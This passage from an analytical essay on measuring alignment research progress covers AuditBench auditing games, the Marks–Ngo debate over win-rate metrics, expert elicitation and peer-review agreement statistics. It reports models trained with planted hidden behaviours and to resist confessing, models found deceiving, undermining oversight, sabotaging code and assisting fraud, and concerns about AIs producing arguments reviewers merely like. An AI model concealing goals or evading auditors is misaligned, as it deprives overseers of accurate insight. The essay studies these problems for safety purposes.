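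These results are good evidence that a method which works on planted behaviours can also work on natural ones. But the researchers knew about both faults in advance, and a model might learn some behaviours more slowly for reasons unrelated to any hidden tendency. The method also requires the auditor to already suspect a behaviour. AuditBench's agent has to form that suspicion itself, which Sheshadri and colleagues found to be one of its main difficulties. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so nobody knows whether it would improve an auditor's chances of success.

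Auditing agents also find faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the tool drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misaligned behaviour from 14 leading models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such discoveries may count for more than any win rate to someone who doubts that planted behaviours resemble real ones. But nobody knows how many faults these models have, so the share that the auditors found is unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom complained of the same missing denominator in mathematics.

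Researchers could build a partial answer key of natural faults with a resource-intensive search, then test whether tools that need fewer resources find the same faults. Kane and colleagues did roughly this with Qwen. But the key would contain only faults that the search found, and would leave out the well-hidden ones that some researchers fear most.

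## The dispute over steering research by an auditing score

About seven months before AuditBench's release, its co-author Marks proposed using such scores to decide which research to do. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Marks wrote that alignment auditing researchers should see their job as building tools that raise an auditing agent's win rate on a standard set of tests. Other alignment researchers objected at length in the comments, and AuditBench's results now make it possible to check some of the predictions.

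### The case for a score

In several other parts of machine learning, Marks says, researchers know what they are trying to improve. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. People who work on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them, try to raise the average reward in standard environments. Someone could game these measures, but in practice this seems to matter little. Alignment researchers can't easily say whether a fix counts as progress. For example, a method that stopped models from cheating on coding tasks but left them flattering users would be useful. Many researchers would still hesitate to call it progress on alignment, because they treat both faults as test cases for a more general solution.

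Marks thinks the lack of an agreed measure causes four problems. The field is hard to grow, because newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which approaches deserve more investment, so researchers argue about it. A few prominent people end up deciding what is important, though they have limited time and disagree with each other. And researchers can't easily tell whether their projects are going well until they publish and see how people react.

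Marks's main example is model diffing, comparing two versions of a model, such as before and after some training, to see what changed. He suspects that developers of diffing techniques would say they test a technique by applying it to some models and seeing whether the results look right. He would rather they gave the technique to an auditing agent and checked whether the agent won more often. The agent might have to discover that a model trained to write insecure code had become misaligned in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

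He invited readers to run that experiment, and two projects came close. Six of the 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had learned to give bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also made them misaligned more broadly. But the agent's task was to describe the training, not to judge whether the model had become misaligned. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a similar test where a tool that describes activations in words did about as well as model diffing. But half of the training data for the models in that test was ordinary chat, and only one of them still showed emergent misalignment. A researcher could therefore raise the score on an emergent misalignment test without detecting much misalignment.

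### Conditions for a good score

Marks hedged his proposal heavily. He claimed only that the win rate is the right kind of quantity for measuring progress, and he listed work that would have to be done first.

Most urgently, researchers needed more and better test models. When he wrote, they had only one good model for open-ended audits, and it wasn't public. AuditBench has since provided 56, so the shortage of numbers has eased, but quality remains difficult. Mixing unrelated text into the training data can remove the traces that make a planted behaviour too easy to find. But Wang and colleagues, in their work on training test models, advise against adding chat data by default, because some models trained this way got worse at conversation and their written reasoning became easier to tell apart from the original model's. They suggest blending the trained model with the original:

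blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Setting q to 1 keeps the planted behaviour and all the damage, while setting it to 0 restores the original model. The builder chooses a value in between, hoping to keep most of the behaviour and lose most of the damage. Wang and colleagues report that this preserves general abilities better, but someone still has to decide how much of the behaviour to give up.

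Marks also wanted tests based on natural faults. He thought it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence for auditing tools came from planted ones. He suggested auditing models that companies had already released and using the faults discovered after release as the answer key. His examples were Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on coding tasks, and a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. These faults are now famous, so the training data of an investigator built on a newer model may include reports of them, and it could identify them from memory. Using recently discovered faults would avoid this problem for a while.

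Finally, the tests would have to change as AI does, making scores harder to compare across years. Such comparisons are much of the reason to have a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best tool wins 60% of runs on this year's tests. Next year's test models are better at concealment, so the same tool wins only 30%, while a new tool wins 50%. The best score has fallen 10 points, even though the new tool is 20 points better than the old one on the same tests. Researchers can discover this improvement by rerunning the old tool, which is easy with agents. They also have to agree that the new tests are more realistic and not just harder.

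More realistic tests may not produce a win rate. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that begin with real coding sessions, which an auditor continues for several turns. Scenarios that auditors invent from scratch are often contrived, and a model can recognise them as tests. But the real sessions have no labels showing where a model misbehaved, so researchers can't score the auditor against a known answer unless they also plant a behaviour in the model.

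Marks also asked for shared software, so that people could compare tools on equal terms. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses AuditBench's public agent, but the two projects' win rates still aren't comparable, because *Distill to Detect* runs 30 sessions per model instead of 16, tells the agent to look for a biased preference, and gives credit only if the agent names the exact preference. Marks says that almost all the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, so a hint about the type of behaviour could make a large difference.

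### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He thinks great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which can't be compared with the old ones on a numerical scale. He also thinks alignment is such a serious problem largely because machine learning researchers chase scores instead of trying to explain how AI systems think. In his view, alignment researchers who also chased scores would be abandoning the explanatory work they are supposed to contribute.

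Marks replied that measurement and understanding are compatible, because one of the best ways to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 when they built a bomb more powerful for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks accepted that a major change in thinking could make today's problems irrelevant. But he said that if this was Ngo's concern, Ngo should either explain why auditing games are a bad problem or object to all concrete problems, whether or not they are scored.

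Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand what it should solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would explain was about as hard as coming up with it. He was happy for researchers to keep track of unsolved problems, but he thought a bad metric was worse than none because it misleads people. He wanted junior researchers to see their job as understanding misalignment better than anyone else, and feared they would instead learn to optimise a proxy someone else had designed.

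He also regarded the drawbacks that Marks had listed as signs of a healthy field. In his view, alignment is confusing, so newcomers should be unsure what to work on. They should disagree about which approaches are promising and pursue different ones, because judging research is the main skill they need to learn. Good researchers don't need to wait to see how a paper is received, since they can check their theories against what they observe. A field that is advancing quickly is hard to join, because outsiders have to learn a new way of thinking.

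This is persuasive about young fields that are doing well, but a stuck field would also have confused newcomers and experts who disagree. Marks made a similar point in his last reply. Even if confusion and disagreement are normal in an immature field, an advance that made it easier to see which approaches were working would still be good.

Another commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* defended Marks for a different reason. The commenter argued that Ngo's view of science assumes researchers can check theories against reality, but alignment theories are hard to check. If only a few experts can check them, everyone else has to trust those experts, and a public test would reduce that dependence.

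Marks strongly agreed that bad metrics are worse than none. He added that bad concrete problems are too, and that he had criticised other researchers for proposing them. He was defending one specific measure, which he had reached after much thought and several technical advances. He asked for arguments about that measure, and the exchange ended there.

Ngo therefore never said what was wrong with the win rate in particular. He also didn't explain why a numerical target is more dangerous than a list of unsolved problems. One possible answer is that people can keep raising a number through small improvements for years without noticing that they have stopped learning anything. The lack of progress would be easier to see on a list where nobody had solved any of the problems.

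Marks also didn't say how anyone would recognise that the win rate had become a bad metric, or what junior researchers would learn from being handed a target. His appeal to his own expertise fits awkwardly with his complaint about prominent people deciding what is important. Whoever chooses the test models largely decides which tools look good. A score could free newcomers from asking an expert about every project, but they would still be following the experts who built the tests.

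### Kuhn, Strevens and Lakatos

Ngo appealed to Thomas Kuhn and Michael Strevens, two writers on how science works, but neither fully supports his position. Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that supporters of rival paradigms, or frameworks for research, disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Each paradigm therefore tends to do well by its own standards, which supports Ngo's doubts about a common scale. But Kuhn also thought that scientists do most of their work between revolutions, solving detailed puzzles by shared standards, and that this work uncovers the anomalies that lead to the next revolution. An auditing score could help organise such work. In Kuhn's account, however, scientists get their shared standards from an achievement impressive enough for others to copy, and it isn't clear that alignment auditing has had one.

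Ngo cited Strevens against the idea that researchers should be supervised by their peers. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Strevens argues that science works because scientists agree to settle their public arguments with empirical evidence, even when they disagree about how strongly a result supports a theory. By this standard, AuditBench is clearly useful. Ngo and Marks could both accept that one tool won 58.0% of runs while disagreeing about what this implies for future AI systems. Researchers would have to agree much more about what the win rate implies to make it everyone's target.

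A test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom neither man mentioned, might suit both. He called a research programme progressive if its researchers keep predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they mostly adjust it to explain results that are already known. Ngo says the real measure of science is the ability to make powerful new predictions, and Marks wants researchers to prove their insights by solving problems. A researcher who believes in SAEs could therefore say in advance which new planted behaviours they will help an agent find. Correct predictions would be evidence of understanding even if the average win rate hardly changed. If the researcher instead blamed the filters or the agent after each failure, outsiders should become more sceptical. Lakatos also thought that a degenerating programme could recover, so a funder couldn't use his test to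 decide exactly when to stop.

### How the score's advice changed

Early results from auditing games show why Ngo's warning deserves attention. In Anthropic's experiment of July 2025, interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data seemed to help the agent most. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment. On AuditBench, however, tools that read or alter activations made almost no difference on average, and the best tools only exchanged text with the model.

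The experiments used different agents and tools, so AuditBench doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. But Marks had noted that the 2025 test model learned from documents that more or less stated its hidden goal. On AuditBench, interpretability tools helped only on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The 2025 result may therefore have depended on how Anthropic trained that one model. Someone who treated the score as a target in August 2025 could easily have spent the next seven months on tools that didn't help with most of AuditBench's models.

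However, Marks had warned that one test model wasn't enough, and a larger test of the kind he proposed exposed the problem. Without either test, people would still be arguing about interpretability tools with less evidence. This supports his case for measuring win rates, but also Ngo's view that researchers shouldn't let the current win rate decide what they work on.

The question matters more when AI agents do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents that search for training methods that raise benchmark scores. Ngo relies on good researchers to notice when a measure has stopped being useful, but an agent told to maximise a score may not notice.

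### Small gains and large ones

Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, made a narrower objection. He expected an auditing method to either almost never or almost always succeed on a given test model. He therefore thought researchers should look for models on which existing methods get 0%, then for techniques that get close to 100%. He cared much less about whether a tool raised an agent's win rate from 50% to 60%. He contrasted auditing research with work on AI capabilities, where researchers often combine many tricks that each add a percentage point or two, and progress on one benchmark usually comes with progress on others. Marks said he took the continuous score more seriously but might change his mind if he thought about it more.

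An average over many models can hide what these views disagree about. If each tool either always or never worked on a given model, solving one more of AuditBench's 56 models would raise a tool's average by 1.8 points. A rise of about two points could therefore mean that a tool had solved a model no other tool could, or that it had helped very slightly with all 56. Roger would be excited by the first result but not much interested in the second. Anyone who uses the score should publish the result for each model as well as the average.

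The counts that Sheshadri and colleagues discuss mostly fit Roger's prediction. With each of three tools, the agent went from almost never identifying the opposition to AI regulation to almost always identifying it. SAEs are an exception, since the agent won only half the time with them. But these examples were chosen because a tool made a big difference, so they favour his prediction. Other counts are ambiguous. With chat alone, the agent won 17 of 64 runs on the four models that defer to mistaken users, which could mean that it nearly always found one of the four or that it sometimes found all of them.

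Roger was clearly right that how well a technique worked would vary greatly between test models. The best tool worked far better on models that had learned from documents than on the others. The hardest models are also close to what he asked for, since most attempts on them fail, but nobody has yet found a technique that works on them.

Roger's prediction that auditing agents would add little held up less well. He thought that researchers who already knew the answer could judge a tool fairly well by trying it themselves, as long as they tried not to cheat. AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap counts against this, since some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. A person might have used it better, so the gap may partly reflect the weakness of this agent. Marks agreed with Roger that building good test models was the hardest and most important part, but still wanted agents because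 a single researcher can rerun an agent's audit several times during a project.

### Test models and dangerous models

Ryan Greenblatt supported the proposal but worried that the test models would differ too much from the AI systems he fears most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditing them by talking to them in clever ways works very well. He doesn't expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. Some very powerful systems might be just as bad at keeping secrets, but those would be easier to audit, so he thinks preparing for them is less valuable.

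AuditBench supports his description of current models. In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before any training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The three best tools all get the model to produce text in unusual ways. They lost most of their advantage on the models trained on conversations that also had the stronger training against confession. If dangerous systems are even better at concealment, ranking tools by their average across all 56 models could favour the wrong ones. But interpretability tools didn't help on the hardest models either, so the results don't show which tools would be better.

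Greenblatt also worried that a tool might help an AI agent much more than a person. A tool that saves effort could make a big difference to an agent that gives up easily, while a person could get the same result by working harder. This seems to have happened to some extent. The agent often didn't use plain text completion, so part of the best tool's lead may come from the helper model making up for that, and a more persistent agent or person might gain less.

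Better test models would address some of these worries, but they take a lot of work. Marks estimated that the first one, which Anthropic used in its game with human teams, took 8 to 12 person-months. About 30% of that probably went into making training on invented documents work. He guessed he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, one model for each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours would take 21 to 42 person-months.

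AuditBench's builders produced many more models by automating much of the process, but they planted each behaviour explicitly. The first model had a hidden goal and developed some bad behaviours that nobody had trained into it directly, which is closer to how many researchers expect real misalignment to work. AuditBench therefore doesn't show whether Marks's lower estimate was right. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a newer tool for comparing models, also mentions the argument that narrowly trained models are too easy to detect to be realistic tests.

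Other commenters doubted that even a perfect score would be reassuring. One said they would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if it passed an audit that had found the planted problem every time, because a model working against its auditors would exploit whatever the auditors had failed to consider. Another distinguished between having a measure now, to guide research, and having one when dangerous systems exist. The win rate is mainly useful for guiding research now. When developers audit a new model, they don't know what is wrong with it, so they can't calculate how often the auditor is right. They have to rely on win rates from test models and assume that the new model is similar enough.

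Developers have already begun to cite auditing games as evidence. A risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, did so, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the games were "not clearly representative".

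## Expert judgement

Someone has to judge, rather than calculate, whether the models in an auditing game resemble the AI systems that people fear, just as someone has to choose the items on a list of open problems or the metrics in a benchmark. Researchers can also ask specialists for such judgements directly and treat the answers as a measure of progress. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this.

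One early attempt was informal. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety, drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, and then tried to forecast when someone would solve alignment. Very few had thought about the second question, and the few who answered it ended up at 2037. The organisers used a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, compared it with a public forecast for AGI, and calculated a 58.73% chance that the solution would come first. The decimals are misleading, since the figure came from a handful of guesses and a standard deviation the organisers had chosen. The calculation also assumed that the two dates were independent, which a commenter doubted.

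The group also had no agreed definition of a solution. One proposal was to ask 15 recognised experts how likely a method was to make advanced AI increase human flourishing, and to call alignment solved if their average answer exceeded a threshold such as 75%. If eight experts said 99% and seven said 50%, the average would be 76% and the method would pass, even though nearly half the panel gave it only an even chance.

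### How an elicitation works

In a full elicitation, the organisers choose the experts, word the question and collect independent ratings. The experts then discuss their ratings and rate again, and the organisers combine the results. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did everything except the discussion and second rating in *Expert Survey*. They wanted to tell funders which of 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, many of them part of alignment, were most promising.

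The survey's organizers invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers used to illustrate the research areas, and 53 took part. Respondents rated only the categories they knew. This makes the ratings better informed, but people who work on an area presumably already thought it important. All but one respondent rated at least one area as both important and tractable.

O'Brien and colleagues spent several weeks on the survey's wording, consulting about 15 experts and running a pilot. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

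O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions affect the ranking. Two years is a short time for theoretical work. The harm threshold also puts an accident that kills 101 people in the same category as human extinction, so two experts could both answer "strongly agree" while worrying about different things.

Each respondent answered once, online and anonymously. Other elicitations add a round of feedback. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts see a summary of the group's anonymous answers before rating again.

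O'Brien and colleagues combined the ratings by multiplying each area's average importance by its average tractability. The table shows five of the areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
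| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Forecasting new abilities ranked first out of 105 research areas, but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have ranked sixth. O'Brien and colleagues say the results are only directional, which seems right.

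The results also depend on the choice to multiply average importance by average tractability. Experts rated access control exactly as important as evaluating deception, and it scored low only because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with a larger budget might reasonably ignore the tractability scores.

Organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends a method from risk analysis for this, Cooke's Classical Model. The method makes sense for estimating the probability of an event but is less useful for rating the importance of a theorem, because there are no test questions about importance with known answers.

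### Agreement beyond chance

Before relying on a panel, it helps to know whether another panel would have said the same. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead, because two panels that reject most papers will agree often even if both decide at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

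Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

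The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74%. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and committee 2 accepted 26.5%. If they had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 61.3% of papers, with both accepting 6.9% and both rejecting 54.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

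The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), for a kappa of 0.34. Authors had withdrawn 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews, and these were counted as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% and kappa is 0.31. Either way, the results are close to those of 2014, so growth doesn't seem to have made reviewing much less consistent.

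The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25. Only three papers were on both lists. Asking experts to name the year's most important alignment results sets them a very similar task.

Few NeurIPS papers are about alignment, so these figures may not apply to it. But NeurIPS reviewers at least share a scoring form and a rough idea of what a good paper looks like. Alignment researchers who disagree about the value of whole research agendas might well judge work less consistently.

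### Why raters differ

Kappa measures how much committees disagree but not why. To investigate the reasons, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + severity of the reviewer + remainder

Cortes and Lawrence split the variation in about 6,000 review scores, given on a ten-point scale, into three parts. They estimated a variance of 1.28 for quality, which is whatever a paper's reviewers have in common, 0.24 for severity, which is a reviewer's tendency to mark everything high or low, and 1.27 for the remainder, which is one reviewer's particular reaction to one paper. Organisers can estimate severity and subtract it, but about half of the variation that is left comes from the individual reviewer's reaction to the paper.

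Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective, but it combines lasting differences of opinion with random noise:

remainder = lasting difference + noise

Each reviewer scored each paper only once, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of the 1.27 was noise.

Repeated ratings would separate lasting differences from noise. If the same person rates the same paper twice, quality, severity and the lasting difference stay the same, so any change in the score is noise. The change includes noise from both ratings, so its variance is twice that of the noise in one rating. If the changes had a variance of 0.8, noise would account for 0.4 of the 1.27 and lasting differences for the other 0.87. Most of the disagreement would then persist however many times the panel voted. If the changes had a variance of 2.4, noise would account for 1.2 of the 1.27, and more ratings would remove nearly all of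 the disagreement.

Reviewers remember their earlier scores when they rate a result again, which makes noise look smaller than it is. If the organisers wait long enough for reviewers to forget, some will have changed their minds for good reasons, which makes noise look larger. A lasting difference between reviewers may also come from one knowing more about the subject rather than from their values. Organisers would have to check whether the differences match the divisions between schools of thought, as in the invented example of two groups rating four results.

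The survey by O'Brien and colleagues can't support even the simpler three-part split. People rated only areas they knew, so different areas mostly had different raters. If access control specialists rate harshly, their field will look less promising than it is.

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and asked why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the senior reviewer said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. Some of the real disagreements were about the value of the contribution. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed, and such disputes should end once both sides see the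 evidence. But the answers covered only about half of the disputed papers, and people may prefer calling a paper borderline to admitting a mistake.

### What discussion does

Discussion can spread this kind of evidence, but it can also make people defer to each other. Suppose four researchers independently rate a theorem 3, 4, 4 and 9, and the 9 comes from someone famous. After they talk, the other three move their ratings halfway towards hers, to 6, 6.5 and 6.5. The average rises from 5 to 7 and the spread of the ratings halves. Even if nobody has learned anything, the organisers could report that experts think highly of the theorem and largely agree.

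When experts discuss their ratings of a result, some may change them out of deference to a respected colleague. The same change would be an improvement if she had pointed out a consequence that the others had missed. The organisers can't distinguish these cases from the final ratings, so they should keep the first ratings and ask people who change their minds to explain why. Hiding names during the discussion also helps, though in a field as small as alignment, people may recognise each other's arguments.

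The NeurIPS experiments suggest that discussion does little to increase agreement between separate committees. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so unanimity within a panel is weaker evidence than it may seem.

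The 2014 scores contain a hint that reviewers also influenced each other. If reviewers had formed their opinions independently, the estimated variances imply that the averages of two three-person committees should have a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with 0.50, but that is the figure for two single reviewers, not for averages of three. The correlation may have been lower than predicted because reviewers on the same committee moved towards each other's views. That would raise agreement within each committee but not between the two, so the model's estimate of a paper's quality would include the committee's shared opinion.

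### How the panel can fix the answer

NeurIPS assigned reviewers to the two committees largely at random, but someone who assembles a panel on alignment has to decide who counts as an expert, and that choice can determine the result in advance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. The table shows their average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

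| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

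If a panel of safety researchers and academics were asked whether the risks are overstated, its average answer would be 3.27 − 1.70w, where w is the share of safety researchers. This equals 3 when w is about 0.16. The panel as a whole would deny that the risks are overstated if more than about one member in six were a safety researcher, and would lean towards saying they are if fewer were. An organiser could therefore get either answer by changing the mix of members, with a panel that looked respectable in both cases.

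The safety researchers' averages are very uncertain. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and all nine of their averages in the full results are consistent with only seven people having answered. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. But a gap of 1.7 points on a five-point scale is large, and it is in the expected direction.

Choosing people by knowledge instead of job does not avoid the problem. Field found that 63% of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew less about such ideas were also less worried, so an organiser who requires familiarity with the safety literature will get a more worried panel. Field suggests that better explanations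 of the basic concepts would help, but the survey can't show whether reading about the risks made people worried or worried people read more about them.

Some answers barely depend on who is on the panel. All three groups thought that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks, and none thought that safety work often wastes time. A panel's conclusions are much more convincing if they stay the same when its membership changes. Organisers can easily check this by reporting each group's average separately.

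### Good practice and importance

Experts agree more when they have specific things to look for. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie proposes eight principles of good research practice, including independent verification and full reporting of negative results. The paper scores eight influential alignment papers 0, 1 or 2 on each principle and reports a kappa of 0.79, far higher than at NeurIPS.

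A second person scored only three of the eight papers, so the kappa comes from 24 pairs of scores, about 20 of which matched. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near matches, treating a two-point disagreement as four times as serious as a one-point disagreement. Both scorers belonged to the project, so the result shows that two colleagues can apply the rubric similarly, but strangers might not.

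The separate pilot that found no independent verification in any of ten papers is also very small. When a sample of n papers contains no cases, the upper end of the 95% interval (using Wilson's method) is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

which is 27.8% for ten papers. Independent verification could therefore be fairly uncommon or almost non-existent. One person did all the coding, and a paper counted only if it cited a replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Replications usually appear after the paper they test, so this approach would miss many of them.

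Two researchers could both give a theorem full marks on such a rubric and still disagree about its importance. Navaie acknowledges that the rubric measures observable practices, which may not reflect research quality or effects on safety.

Reviewers for NeurIPS 2014 also seem to have found it harder to agree on which papers would matter than on which were good. They scored each paper for quality and said whether it might have a major impact. The correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.55 for average quality and 0.27 for impact. The true gap may be smaller, because the impact question allowed only two answers, which tends to lower a correlation.

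Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, quality scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range. Citations are also a doubtful measure of value. But one rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones, so a funder should hesitate before abandoning a line of work because one panel disliked it.

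Agreement would not have solved this problem. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

### Judging the work and judging how someone produced it

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Suppose some professors write a textbook on string theory. A physicist can read it and check the equations, which is output-focused evaluation. Most people can't do this, but they can ask whether the professors are competent and honest, which is process-focused evaluation. In practice people usually combine the two.

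Reviewers at NeurIPS don't know who wrote a paper, so they have to rely mostly on the output. Navaie's rubric is mostly about the process, such as whether anyone outside the team tested the claim. A panel that knows whose work it is judging can consider both the output and the process, but it may also give a famous researcher's weak idea too much credit.

The distinction matters most for conceptual research, which has no experiments or proofs to check and which Carlsmith thinks people evaluate poorly. He adds that continuing disagreement about existing alignment research may be evidence of this. Reviewers can often tell that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but this is harder to know of an AI system, which might have learned to produce arguments that reviewers like. They would therefore have to judge its output more carefully in the area where their judgement is least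 reliable. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first do large amounts of empirical alignment research, which is easier to check, and that some of it will improve the methods for evaluating the rest.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do research that needs expert evaluation. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for AI use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

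They rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 and the data paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, but the authors thought they had chosen their data badly and drawn conclusions that didn't follow. In the data paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could be useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

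Experts can assess research that the other measures can't. The agents' papers had no citations and solved no problem on anyone's list, and no benchmark covered their questions. Nguyen could still explain what was wrong with the argument, because he had spent months on the same problem. He and the other reviewer could also recognise partial value, noting that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas and that some minor findings were interesting.

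Experts also seem better than AI reviewers at deciding which faults matter. The AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working. But they listed the serious ones, such as hand-picked examples, among many small ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Anyone with only the AI reviews would have seen most of the problems without knowing that a few were fatal.

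The experiment has clear limits as a measurement. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they might have undervalued a different approach. Each paper received one set of scores, so nobody can calculate how well reviewers agreed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. A repeat of the data task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model or set-up. The repeat doesn't address the choice of judges.

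Kirgis and colleagues had also asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept, so most were right to expect failure. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. The collaborators disagreed afterwards about why the agents had failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had reasoned badly or become stuck on their first ideas.

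That disagreement affects what to do next, since each explanation suggests a different way to improve the agents. The personas study is now public, along with the agent's paper and logs, and Kirgis and colleagues have invited other experts to judge the material. Blind reviewers with different views on AI progress could grade the agent's paper alongside papers written by humans, which would show how much the verdict depended on who gave it.

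## Reading several measures together

Citation counts, solved list items, benchmarks, auditing games and expert judgement fail in different ways, so reading them together can reveal problems that a reader would miss by relying on any one of them. The last column of the table gives the dispute that most undermines each measure, though most measures are subject to several.

| Measure | What it counts | Whose values it builds in | How fast it responds | How someone could game it | Dispute that defeats it |
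|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation counts | Later papers that cite the work | Thousands of authors, plus whoever chooses the database and field | Years | Citing one's own group; choosing a favourable subfield | Whether a result is true, since people cite work they haven't checked |
| Solved list items | Listed problems that someone has solved | The list's authors | Months or years | Splitting easy items; marking generously | Which dangers, and so which problems, matter |
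| Benchmarks | Scores on fixed tests | The benchmark's designers | Hours or days | Training on the test; repeating runs until one gets lucky | Whether to aim for understanding or for success at a task |
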